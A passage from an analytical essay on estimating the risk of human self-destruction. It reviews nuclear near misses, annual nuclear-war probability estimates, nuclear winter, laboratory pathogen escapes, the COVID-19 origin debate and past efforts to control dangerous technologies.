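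All three explanations could be partly true, but they support different forecasts. If deterrence has prevented nuclear war, the risk should rise when one side's weapons become vulnerable or its leader stops weighing consequences. If the taboo has prevented it, a single use of a nuclear weapon could weaken the taboo everywhere. If the world has mostly been lucky, the decades without nuclear war give little reason to expect more of them.

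### October 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman describes several points at which the crisis could have turned into a nuclear war.

On October 27, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain thought a world war might have started and ordered the torpedo armed, until another officer calmed him. Hellman thinks a 25 percent chance of launch is not an unreasonable estimate, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett,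 2018) cites a conflicting account, in which the second officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed the captain but the submarine never came close to launching. Whether Arkhipov's refusal alone saved the world, as the popular story claims, depends on which witness is right.

The same day, Captain Chuck Maultsby got lost over the Arctic in a U-2 spy plane and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. Maultsby left Soviet airspace before any of the fighters met. About an hour after his error, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy reconsidered.

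An American invasion of Cuba was probably the most direct way the crisis could have led to nuclear war. At first, Kennedy and most of his advisers favored air strikes followed by an invasion, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still recommending an invasion on October 28. Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel one, and this became public only in 1992. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". Kennedy had kept the crisis secret for a week, and by the end of it he and some of his advisers had come to prefer a blockade.

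The participants disagreed about how close they had come. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, and McNamara wondered whether he would live out the week. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought there was no real risk of one. The estimates differ partly because Kennedy's was for war of any kind. But none of these men knew about the torpedo or the battlefield weapons at the time, so they were all judging the risk without important facts.

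### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Engineers had accidentally loaded a training tape into the warning system, one of many human errors listed by Simon Beard, who studies extinction risks at Cambridge. Fighter jets and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

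A popular story about the November alarm probably comes from another false alarm, in June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. In the story, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and Brzezinski was about to call President Jimmy Carter when he learned it was a mistake. The call at that hour doesn't fit the November alarm, which began in mid-morning, Washington time. Bomber crews prepared to take off in June too, but stood down when no other sensor showed an attack. In both cases, separate instruments exposed the error before anyone asked the president for a decision. An alarm that lasted longer, or came during a crisis like the one in 1962, could have been much more dangerous.

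The 1983 case came at a worse time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. On September 26, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center near Moscow, had minutes to judge the report. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars had detected nothing. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

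Petrov could not launch missiles, although many retellings say he saved the world, as if he had refused to press a button. If he had reported the alarm as real, the warning would have gone to senior commanders, who could also have seen that the radars showed nothing and that the apparent attack was oddly small. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the Soviet leadership would have launched missiles on such a warning. Still, by relying on his own judgment, Petrov removed one source of pressure on leaders who seriously feared an American first strike. A different officer might have passed the alarm along.

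### From near misses to an annual risk

Hellman uses the Concorde to explain how near misses can reveal the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened. The supersonic airliner had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tire burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. Before then, Concorde tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps could have revealed the danger before the crash.

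The simplest version for nuclear war has two steps, the chance of a close call in a given year and the chance that a close call leads to war. One list has 16 close calls between 1953 and 2022, a span of 69 years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives

(16 + 1)/(69 + 2) = 17/71, or about 24 percent

for a close call in any year. None of the 16 led to nuclear war, so the rule gives

(0 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 1/18, or about 5.6 percent

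for the chance that the next one does. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 percent a year.

This calculation depends almost entirely on the number of years without nuclear war, so it isn't an independent check on the estimate from that number alone. If k is the number of close calls, the product is (k + 1)/71 × 1/(k + 2). Since k + 1 and k + 2 are nearly equal, they almost cancel, leaving about 1/71, or 1.4 percent. Laplace's rule gives the same figure for 69 quiet years without using close calls. With 5 close calls the product is 1.2 percent, and with 60 it is 1.4 percent. Each extra close call raises the estimated chance of another but lowers the estimated chance that one ends in war. To learn more from near misses than from the quiet years alone, we need separate evidence about how close each one came to war.

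Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year. He rejects 10 percent because it would make survival since 1955 very unlikely, which is a sound argument. He argues that 0.1 percent is too low because it would take about 1,000 years to add up to a significant chance of war. At one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. This second argument depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each such crisis has a chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, they add 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year. With Bundy's odds of 1 in 100, they add only 0.015 percent.

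In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler studied the narrower risk of a war between the United States and Russia that starts because one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Rethink Priorities reports their median estimate as 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Beard gives the lower end as 0.001 percent. The range is so wide that the median is of very little use.

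Rodriguez combined the historical record with surveys and forecasts to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1.1 percent for any such war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. Her sources differ widely. A 2005 survey of experts implied about 2 percent a year for a nuclear attack of any kind, while in 2018 forecasters with strong track records gave 0.4 percent for a deadly attack by a state. The security scholar Peter Scoblic later raised the US–Russian figure to 0.65 percent because the two countries had abandoned most of their arms control agreements and were developing new weapons. His figure was a baseline that left out Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

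| Estimate | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rule | Nuclear war after a close call | 1.3% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% (0.1–10%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Scoblic | US–Russian nuclear war, before the 2022 invasion | 0.65% |
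| Baum and colleagues | Any nuclear war | No estimate |

These figures describe different events, so their apparent agreement on roughly 1 percent is misleading. A false alarm is only one way for a US–Russian nuclear war to start, yet the median estimate for war from a false alarm is more than twice Rodriguez's figure for US–Russian nuclear war from any cause. Several of the estimates also start from the same absence of nuclear war since 1945, so their similarity adds little confidence.

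Baum and colleagues compiled the largest set of evidence, with 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin and 60 historical incidents, but they did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. They thought any estimate would require too much guesswork, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. A 2014 report that Pelopidas co-wrote for the think tank Chatham House concluded that many came very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais wrote in 2017 that none had.

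### Danger or working safeguards?

Rodriguez noticed that many accounts of false alarms end with officers finding no other sign of an attack and tracing the fault. In 1960, for example, an early warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty after detecting the rising moon. Rodriguez leans slightly toward the optimist's view that this was a successful test of the safeguards, rather than the pessimist's view that it was a near miss, but calls the evidence very weak.

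If each of the 16 close calls had a 20 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that all of them would end peacefully was about 3 percent, so the average risk was probably lower than 20 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the chance of 16 peaceful outcomes is 44 percent, and at 1 percent it is 85 percent. The record is consistent with both of these lower figures, so the outcomes alone can't settle how dangerous the close calls were, even to within a factor of five.

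Details of the incidents are more useful, such as how many independent barriers were left when an incident stopped. The Goldsboro bomb had one switch left. In 1979, the radars, the satellites, the commanders and the president all still stood between the false alarm and a launch. It also matters whether a planned check stopped the incident or a person improvised. In 1999, during a standoff with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an American superior's order that might have led to combat. That is alarming because nobody had designed the refusal as a safeguard, and another officer could have obeyed.

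Working safeguards should also improve as engineers learn from each failure, so similar failures should become rarer and officers should catch them sooner. Rodriguez found some signs of this, such as better American warning radars, but fewer than she expected. Newer digital systems may also be more vulnerable to cyberattack. Because governments keep recent incidents secret, an apparent decline in failures may not be real.

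On this evidence, the false alarms look more like cases of safeguards working, while the Cuban crisis looks more dangerous. In 1979, a second set of instruments could show that the first was wrong, but Kennedy had no instrument that could detect the nuclear weapons waiting for an invasion force. Most of the risk may therefore be concentrated in a few severe crises. Hellman suspects that the worst month of the Cuban crisis carried more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. If so, the number of technical faults would be a poor guide to the total risk, and one new crisis could matter more than decades of false alarms.

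### How far experts disagree

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tested whether experts could do better when given a specific crisis (*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, 2025). They held three workshops on imagined confrontations in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each of the 12 scenarios began with 25 deaths. The 36 participants, who included nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters, estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to higher ones, up to a nuclear attack on a US state.

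For one China scenario, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 powers of ten. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimate implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Many of the participants who gave the smallest numbers probably meant "never". But the estimates varied so much that the researchers could not tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous. Participants' expertise made no difference to their estimates.

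The participants' estimates were also overconfident about how a war would start. In discussion, most of them stressed that the path to nuclear war was uncertain. Yet on average they gave a 70 to 75 percent chance to a single sequence of steps if all-out war occurred, and they disagreed about which sequence was most likely, naming between five and eight different ones for each scenario.

In about two-thirds of cases, the estimates implied that leaders would have a reasonable prospect of stopping escalation after a first nuclear strike. Whether they could do so is one of the oldest disputes in nuclear strategy. In 2022, a forecasting group called Samotsvety put the chance that a NATO–Russian nuclear war would reach London at 18 percent. Scoblic responded with an estimate of 65 percent. Participants at the Carnegie workshops generally agreed that if an enemy used a nuclear weapon first, concern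 for the taboo would hardly affect the American response. So even if the taboo prevents a first strike, it may do little to limit a nuclear war once one has started.

Leaders act on such estimates anyway. As Kwong and colleagues recount, the journalist Bob Woodward reported that in late 2022 US intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The Biden administration responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Nobody can check the estimate, because Russia withdrew from the city before its troops were surrounded.

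Kwong and colleagues still think forecasting is useful for showing where experts disagree, but they want forecasters to publish their uncertainty instead of quoting a risk to two or three digits. An estimate of 1.1 percent a year for nuclear war is far too precise by that standard.

### The position in late 2026

Several restraints reflected in the long record have weakened. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot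 be won and must never be fought". But they announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count about 9,745 usable warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will probably start to rise in the coming years. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

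Governments have set off 2,056 nuclear test explosions since 1945, more than half of them American (Giacomo, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). The United States has not tested since 1992. In October 2025, Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) found in December that it was unclear what would change, if anything. Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the global test ban treaty in 2023, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. Even so, the world reached its longest period without a nuclear explosion since the first test in 1945 on January 14, 2026, as Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*.

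Nuclear-armed states are also fighting more. SIPRI counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, four of which involved at least one nuclear power. In May, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. On June 1, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with more than 100 drones smuggled into Russia, and reportedly damaged about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

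These attacks count against the idea that nuclear weapons keep a country safe from attack. They are also evidence of restraint, since neither Pakistan nor Russia replied with a nuclear weapon, and India and Pakistan both took steps to limit the fighting. Someone who believes safeguards are strong can count 2025 as further evidence. But each attack also creates a risk that a leader will misjudge the other side, and if years like 2025 become normal, a risk estimate based on the average year since 1945 would be too low.

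### From nuclear war to extinction

Most of the estimates above cover any nuclear war, from a single warhead to thousands. Blast, fire and radiation from even the largest war would not reach everyone, so the case for extinction depends mainly on nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, and could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

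In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used models to estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people and that one between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion. In 2018, by contrast, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had simulated a war with 100 bombs in South Asia and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the simulation included far too little fuel to represent dense cities.

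Researchers disagree about how much would burn, whether the fires would merge into firestorms and how high the smoke would rise. The two wartime bombings don't settle the dispute, because a firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. A committee of the US National Academies found in 2025 that large uncertainties remained at nearly every step, from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies. Less soot would mean fewer deaths from famine, but the fires and blasts could still kill tens of millions.

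Even in the worst of these estimates, roughly three billion people survive, many of them in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be milder. Extinction would require the famine to reach every refuge, or something else to kill the survivors. A collapse without recovery is easier to imagine, but its probability cannot be estimated from models of soot and crops.

Experts judge nuclear war to be much more likely than human extinction from it. A 2008 survey that Rodriguez cites implies an annual risk of 0.39 percent for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people and 0.011 percent for human extinction through nuclear war, a ratio of about 35 to 1. The extinction risk comes to about 1.1 percent over a century. Beard cites a later survey that put the annual chance of a nuclear war that could cause extinction at 0.05 percent, or nearly 5 percent a century, though many such wars might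 not cause it. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent over the next hundred years. If nuclear war has a 1.1 percent chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 67 percent, and Ord's estimate then implies that roughly one in 670 centuries with a nuclear war would end in existential catastrophe.

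## Laboratory accidents and biological weapons programs

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, but thousands of laboratories handle germs that could start an outbreak. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that the United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2008. The nuclear record since 1945 consists of near misses, whereas germs have repeatedly escaped from laboratories, killed people outside them and, in one case, probably spread around the world. Forecasters can therefore count actual escapes, although the people who know about one often have reasons to hide it.

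### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the last natural case in the world. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. Parker died on September 11. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Health officials stopped the outbreak by tracing, isolating and vaccinating Parker's contacts.

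After smallpox from a London laboratory killed two people in 1973, the British government introduced a safety code and set up a group of experts to inspect laboratories. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) describes how little the inspection achieved in Birmingham. In 1976, an inspector spent half a day there and did not check the laboratory against the code's list of requirements. He recommended approval even though the laboratory had no airlock or shower, partly because its head had a reputation for careful work. The head later left the experiments to a student whom the inspectors had never heard of, and staff began doing some of the work outside the safety cabinet.

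By 1978, the laboratory had agreed to stop smallpox work at the end of the year, and its staff were hurrying to examine 22 more strains before then. Shooter believed that one of those strains infected Parker. If so, the decision to stop the work, which was meant to improve safety, temporarily increased the risk of an outbreak by setting a deadline.

The investigators never established how the virus reached her, though they thought an air duct was the most likely route. A court dismissed the case against the university, which disputed much of the report. The investigators also re-examined a 1966 outbreak that infected 73 people and probably began with a photographer who worked in the same studio. Nobody had held a formal inquiry at the time because people assumed travelers had brought the disease. Shooter thought the laboratory was a likely source, so a pre-1978 count of laboratory escapes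 would probably have missed one.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

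Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got permission to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list the government had drawn up to compensate relatives. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They could map 66 of the 77 patients, and 60 of those had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometers south from the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometers away. The wind blew in that direction on April 2, 1979, just before the first people fell ill, and rarely did so during the rest of the month. They concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air.

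*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it. The military did not tell local health authorities about the accident, and they might have saved more people if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so this accident could not have caused a pandemic. But the government was able to deny for 13 years an accident that killed at least 66 people in a large city, and a smaller one would be far easier to hide.

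### SARS and the 1977 influenza

Health authorities contained the SARS epidemic in July 2003. Over the next nine months, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Only one person fell ill in Singapore and one in Taiwan. In Beijing, the virus spread from two researchers to other people and killed one researcher's mother. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan et al., 2023) lists 11 cases and 747 exposed people in the Beijing outbreak, which health workers also contained.

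The influenza virus that appeared in China in May 1977 spread worldwide. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950 that had stopped circulating in 1957, and it mostly affected people 26 or younger, who had no immunity to it. Flu viruses change constantly, so someone had almost certainly kept this one in a freezer.

In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall compare three explanations for the strain's return. They consider deliberate release unlikely, since Soviet weapons scientists mainly used flu research as a cover for other work. An accident in a single laboratory fits poorly with the virus's appearance in three parts of northeast China at almost the same time. They favor a failed vaccine trial, partly because many samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine viruses. A leading Chinese virologist also told a colleague that vaccine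 trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus.

The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but it relied on the laboratories' own accounts. Rozo and Gronvall found that published explanations later shifted toward an accident as scientists argued over gain-of-function research, which gives germs new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* still treats both an accident and a vaccine trial as possible causes. Either way, people probably caused a global epidemic, but a failed vaccine trial would be weaker evidence that ordinary laboratory work is dangerous. The virus was mild, with a death rate slightly below that of normal seasonal flu.

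### What the counts leave out

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, gathered 71 events from earlier lists, government reports, books and news stories. They included only events involving dangerous germs, but counted attacks, missing samples and exposures that made nobody ill. Their search was not systematic, and they call the total a lower bound.

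Blacksell and colleagues searched a medical database and three biosafety sources for reports in English, Chinese and German. They excluded exposures that did not lead to infection and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. More than half of the infections were salmonella, and 109 came from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in the United States. The largest escape, in 2019, infected 10,528 people after a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant. The 309 infections and 71 events are counts of different things, so we can't combine them into one accident rate.

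Both counts depend heavily on where researchers looked. Of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events, 28 fall between 2003 and 2006. An activist group, the Sunshine Project, obtained accident records for those years from American universities through public-records requests. Research on dangerous germs also expanded after the 2001 anthrax attacks, so some of this concentration may reflect a real increase. But a separate review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 events.

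An anonymous survey in Belgium gives a rough idea of how many laboratory infections go unreported. It covered 2007 to 2012 and found 74 to 95 infections beyond the three that were publicly known, so the true number was at least about 26 times the public one. Canada, where laboratories must report incidents, shows a similar gap. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections there in 22 years, while *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* lists three confirmed infections in one year. A wider search also finds more infections. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, published by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues in 2025, reports 712 from 2000 to 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review.

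These corrections apply mainly to small accidents, because a single technician's illness can go unnoticed. People would notice a pandemic, although they may be wrong about where it came from.

### From an accident to a pandemic

Most laboratory accidents harm nobody. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, and none of the infected workers died or passed the disease on.

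To estimate a pandemic rate from such figures, a forecaster has to multiply the number of infections per year by the share that involve a germ able to spread easily between people, the chance that the worker infects someone else, and the chance that the outbreak then escapes control. The table starts with two infections a year, about the rate that Manheim and Lewis give for the most tightly regulated germs in the United States. The 15 percent comes from the arms control scientist Lynn Klotz, who applied it to the release of a germ resembling bird flu. The other values are illustrative guesses.

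| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per year | 2 | 2 |
| Germ spreads easily between people | 1% | 20% |
| Worker infects someone else | 5% | 30% |
| Outbreak escapes control | 1% | 15% |
| Resulting pandemics | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 56 years |

The two answers differ by a factor of 1,800, although they start from the same accident rate. The record does little to narrow the range. If each of the 11 infected American workers had had a 20 percent chance of infecting someone else, there would still have been about a 9 percent chance that none of them did. Many of the germs they worked with also spread poorly between people. One of three SARS escapes spread beyond the first people infected. *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, 2025) used incidents since 2000 to predict which would become large outbreaks, but its estimates had wide margins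 of error.

Correcting for unreported accidents raises the estimated number of accidents, but it also lowers the estimated danger of each one, because the added accidents ended without disaster. The estimated pandemic rate therefore may not rise. The same reasoning applies to nuclear close calls.

### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident. Many of the first known patients in Wuhan, China, lived near or had links to a market that sold live wild animals. Samples from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. SARS had earlier reached people through the wildlife trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the samples cannot show whether an animal or a person left the virus there.

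Wuhan also has a leading center for research on bat coronaviruses, while the closest known relatives of the virus come from bats more than 1,000 kilometers away. In 2018, the center's scientists joined a proposal to modify related viruses, though the US military's research agency declined to fund it. But nobody has shown that the laboratory had the virus, or a close enough relative to produce it, before the outbreak. China has withheld information that could help test both explanations, including early genetic sequences and laboratory safety records.

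Official assessments are also split. By January 2025, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin with low confidence. The FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, as did the Department of Energy and the CIA with low confidence. They all agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent in 2020. The White House endorsed a laboratory origin in April. In June, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favored an animal origin but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without more information from China. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 percent and a research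 accident 21 percent.

We can measure how much the answer matters by counting the global epidemics that people started in the 80 years from 1946 through 2025 and applying Laplace's rule.

| Epidemics counted | Chance of another next year | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 11% |
| Either the 1977 influenza or COVID-19 | 2.4% | 21% |
| Both | 3.7% | 30% |

If the 1977 influenza is counted, a laboratory origin for COVID-19 would raise the annual rate from 2.4 to 3.7 percent. With the survey's average probability of 21 percent for a laboratory origin, the estimate is 2.7 percent. These calculations use the same rate for the 1950s and today, although there are now many more laboratories and better safety rules.

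Learning whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory would change estimates of how deadly an accident can be much more than estimates of how often accidents happen. The 1977 influenza was milder than an ordinary flu season, whereas the WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If it came from a laboratory, it would be by far the deadliest known research accident. Those deaths came to about 0.2 percent of humanity, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Knowing the origin would not show how likely a far deadlier germ is, which is the main question for self-destruction.

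### The Soviet program and the rarity of attacks

The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969 (Medical Xpress, 2016), and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of scientists.

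*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Soviet officials continued to conceal the weapons program even after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested sharing some information with the United States. The defense minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. That August, the foreign minister told the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons." Public promises of restraint are therefore poor evidence that governments have stopped building these weapons.

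The record of attacks is much more reassuring. Manheim and Lewis found few credible cases after 1975. An anthrax outbreak killed at least 82 people during Rhodesia's civil war in the late 1970s. The government allegedly spread the disease, but researchers dispute the cause. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, despite having plenty of money. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

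Governments have built biological weapons far more often than they have used them. Leaders may have feared retaliation, doubted that they could control the weapons or thought them shameful, and these explanations support different forecasts. Fear of losing control, for example, would restrain a government less if it had a vaccine for its own population. The failures of small groups also become less reassuring as more people acquire the necessary skills.

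The 2001 letters offer a rough check on Sotos's calculation about scientists who could end civilization. If there had been 180,000 people with the relevant skills throughout the 50 years since the convention took effect in 1975, there would have been one known deadly attack in nine million scientist-years. Sotos's most alarming scenario, with a median survival time of 39 years, assumes one civilization-ending act per ten million scientist-years. Such acts would be almost as common as known deadly attacks, and the only one on record killed five people. There were fewer such scientists in the past, so the true rate of attacks may have been higher, but one would still need a reason to think that most attacks would be catastrophic.

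### Risky research and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work voluntarily. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017.

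In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy. It also barred such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects, and some scientists objected that the definition of dangerous research was so vague that it covered useful work on diseases such as tuberculosis. Officials had 120 days to write the policy but missed the September deadline. A funding ban gives the government considerable power over university laboratories, but much less over companies and other countries. The order also asked for a plan to oversee research that receives no federal money.

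Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward creating mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The bacteria might also have few natural enemies to stop their spread. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade. They asked other researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real.

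At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, scientists debated which research to restrict, since individual mirror molecules may be useful as drugs. Scientists issued the warning about mirror bacteria unusually early, before anyone had a working product, a military program or much money at stake. That makes restraint easier, but because nobody yet knows how to make mirror bacteria, their absence is not evidence that restraint has worked.

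## Dangerous technologies that were brought under control

Governments have also controlled dangers that were already doing harm, unlike mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Four of the best-known successes are the recovery of the ozone layer, the eradication of smallpox, the fall in airline accidents and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The table compares them with leaded gasoline, which took almost a century to eliminate, and greenhouse gases, which are still accumulating.

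| Danger | Warning | Control | Years between | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974, chemists' paper | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | Thinner ozone layer, more skin cancer |
| Smallpox | 1796, first vaccine | 1977, last natural case | 181 | At least 300 million deaths in the twentieth century alone |
| Air crashes | 1908, first passenger death | 1944, international safety rules | 36 | Thousands of deaths, and tens of thousands since |
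| Nuclear fallout | 1954, Castle Bravo test | 1963, partial test ban | 9 | Probably thousands of cancers |
| Leaded gasoline | 1924, refinery deaths | 2021, last country stops sales | 97 | Possibly more than a million early deaths a year |
| Greenhouse gases | 1965, report to the US president | Not yet | 61 so far | About 1.5°C of warming in 2024 |

These intervals depend heavily on the dates chosen. Smallpox took 181 years to eradicate counting from the vaccine, but ten counting from the start of the final campaign. The ozone interval is 13 years if control means the signing of a treaty, and 22 if it means the end of most production in rich countries.

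### The ozone layer

For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but factories kept making CFCs for other uses. In 1985, British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. The damage was far worse than scientists had forecast, as Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) note in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*.

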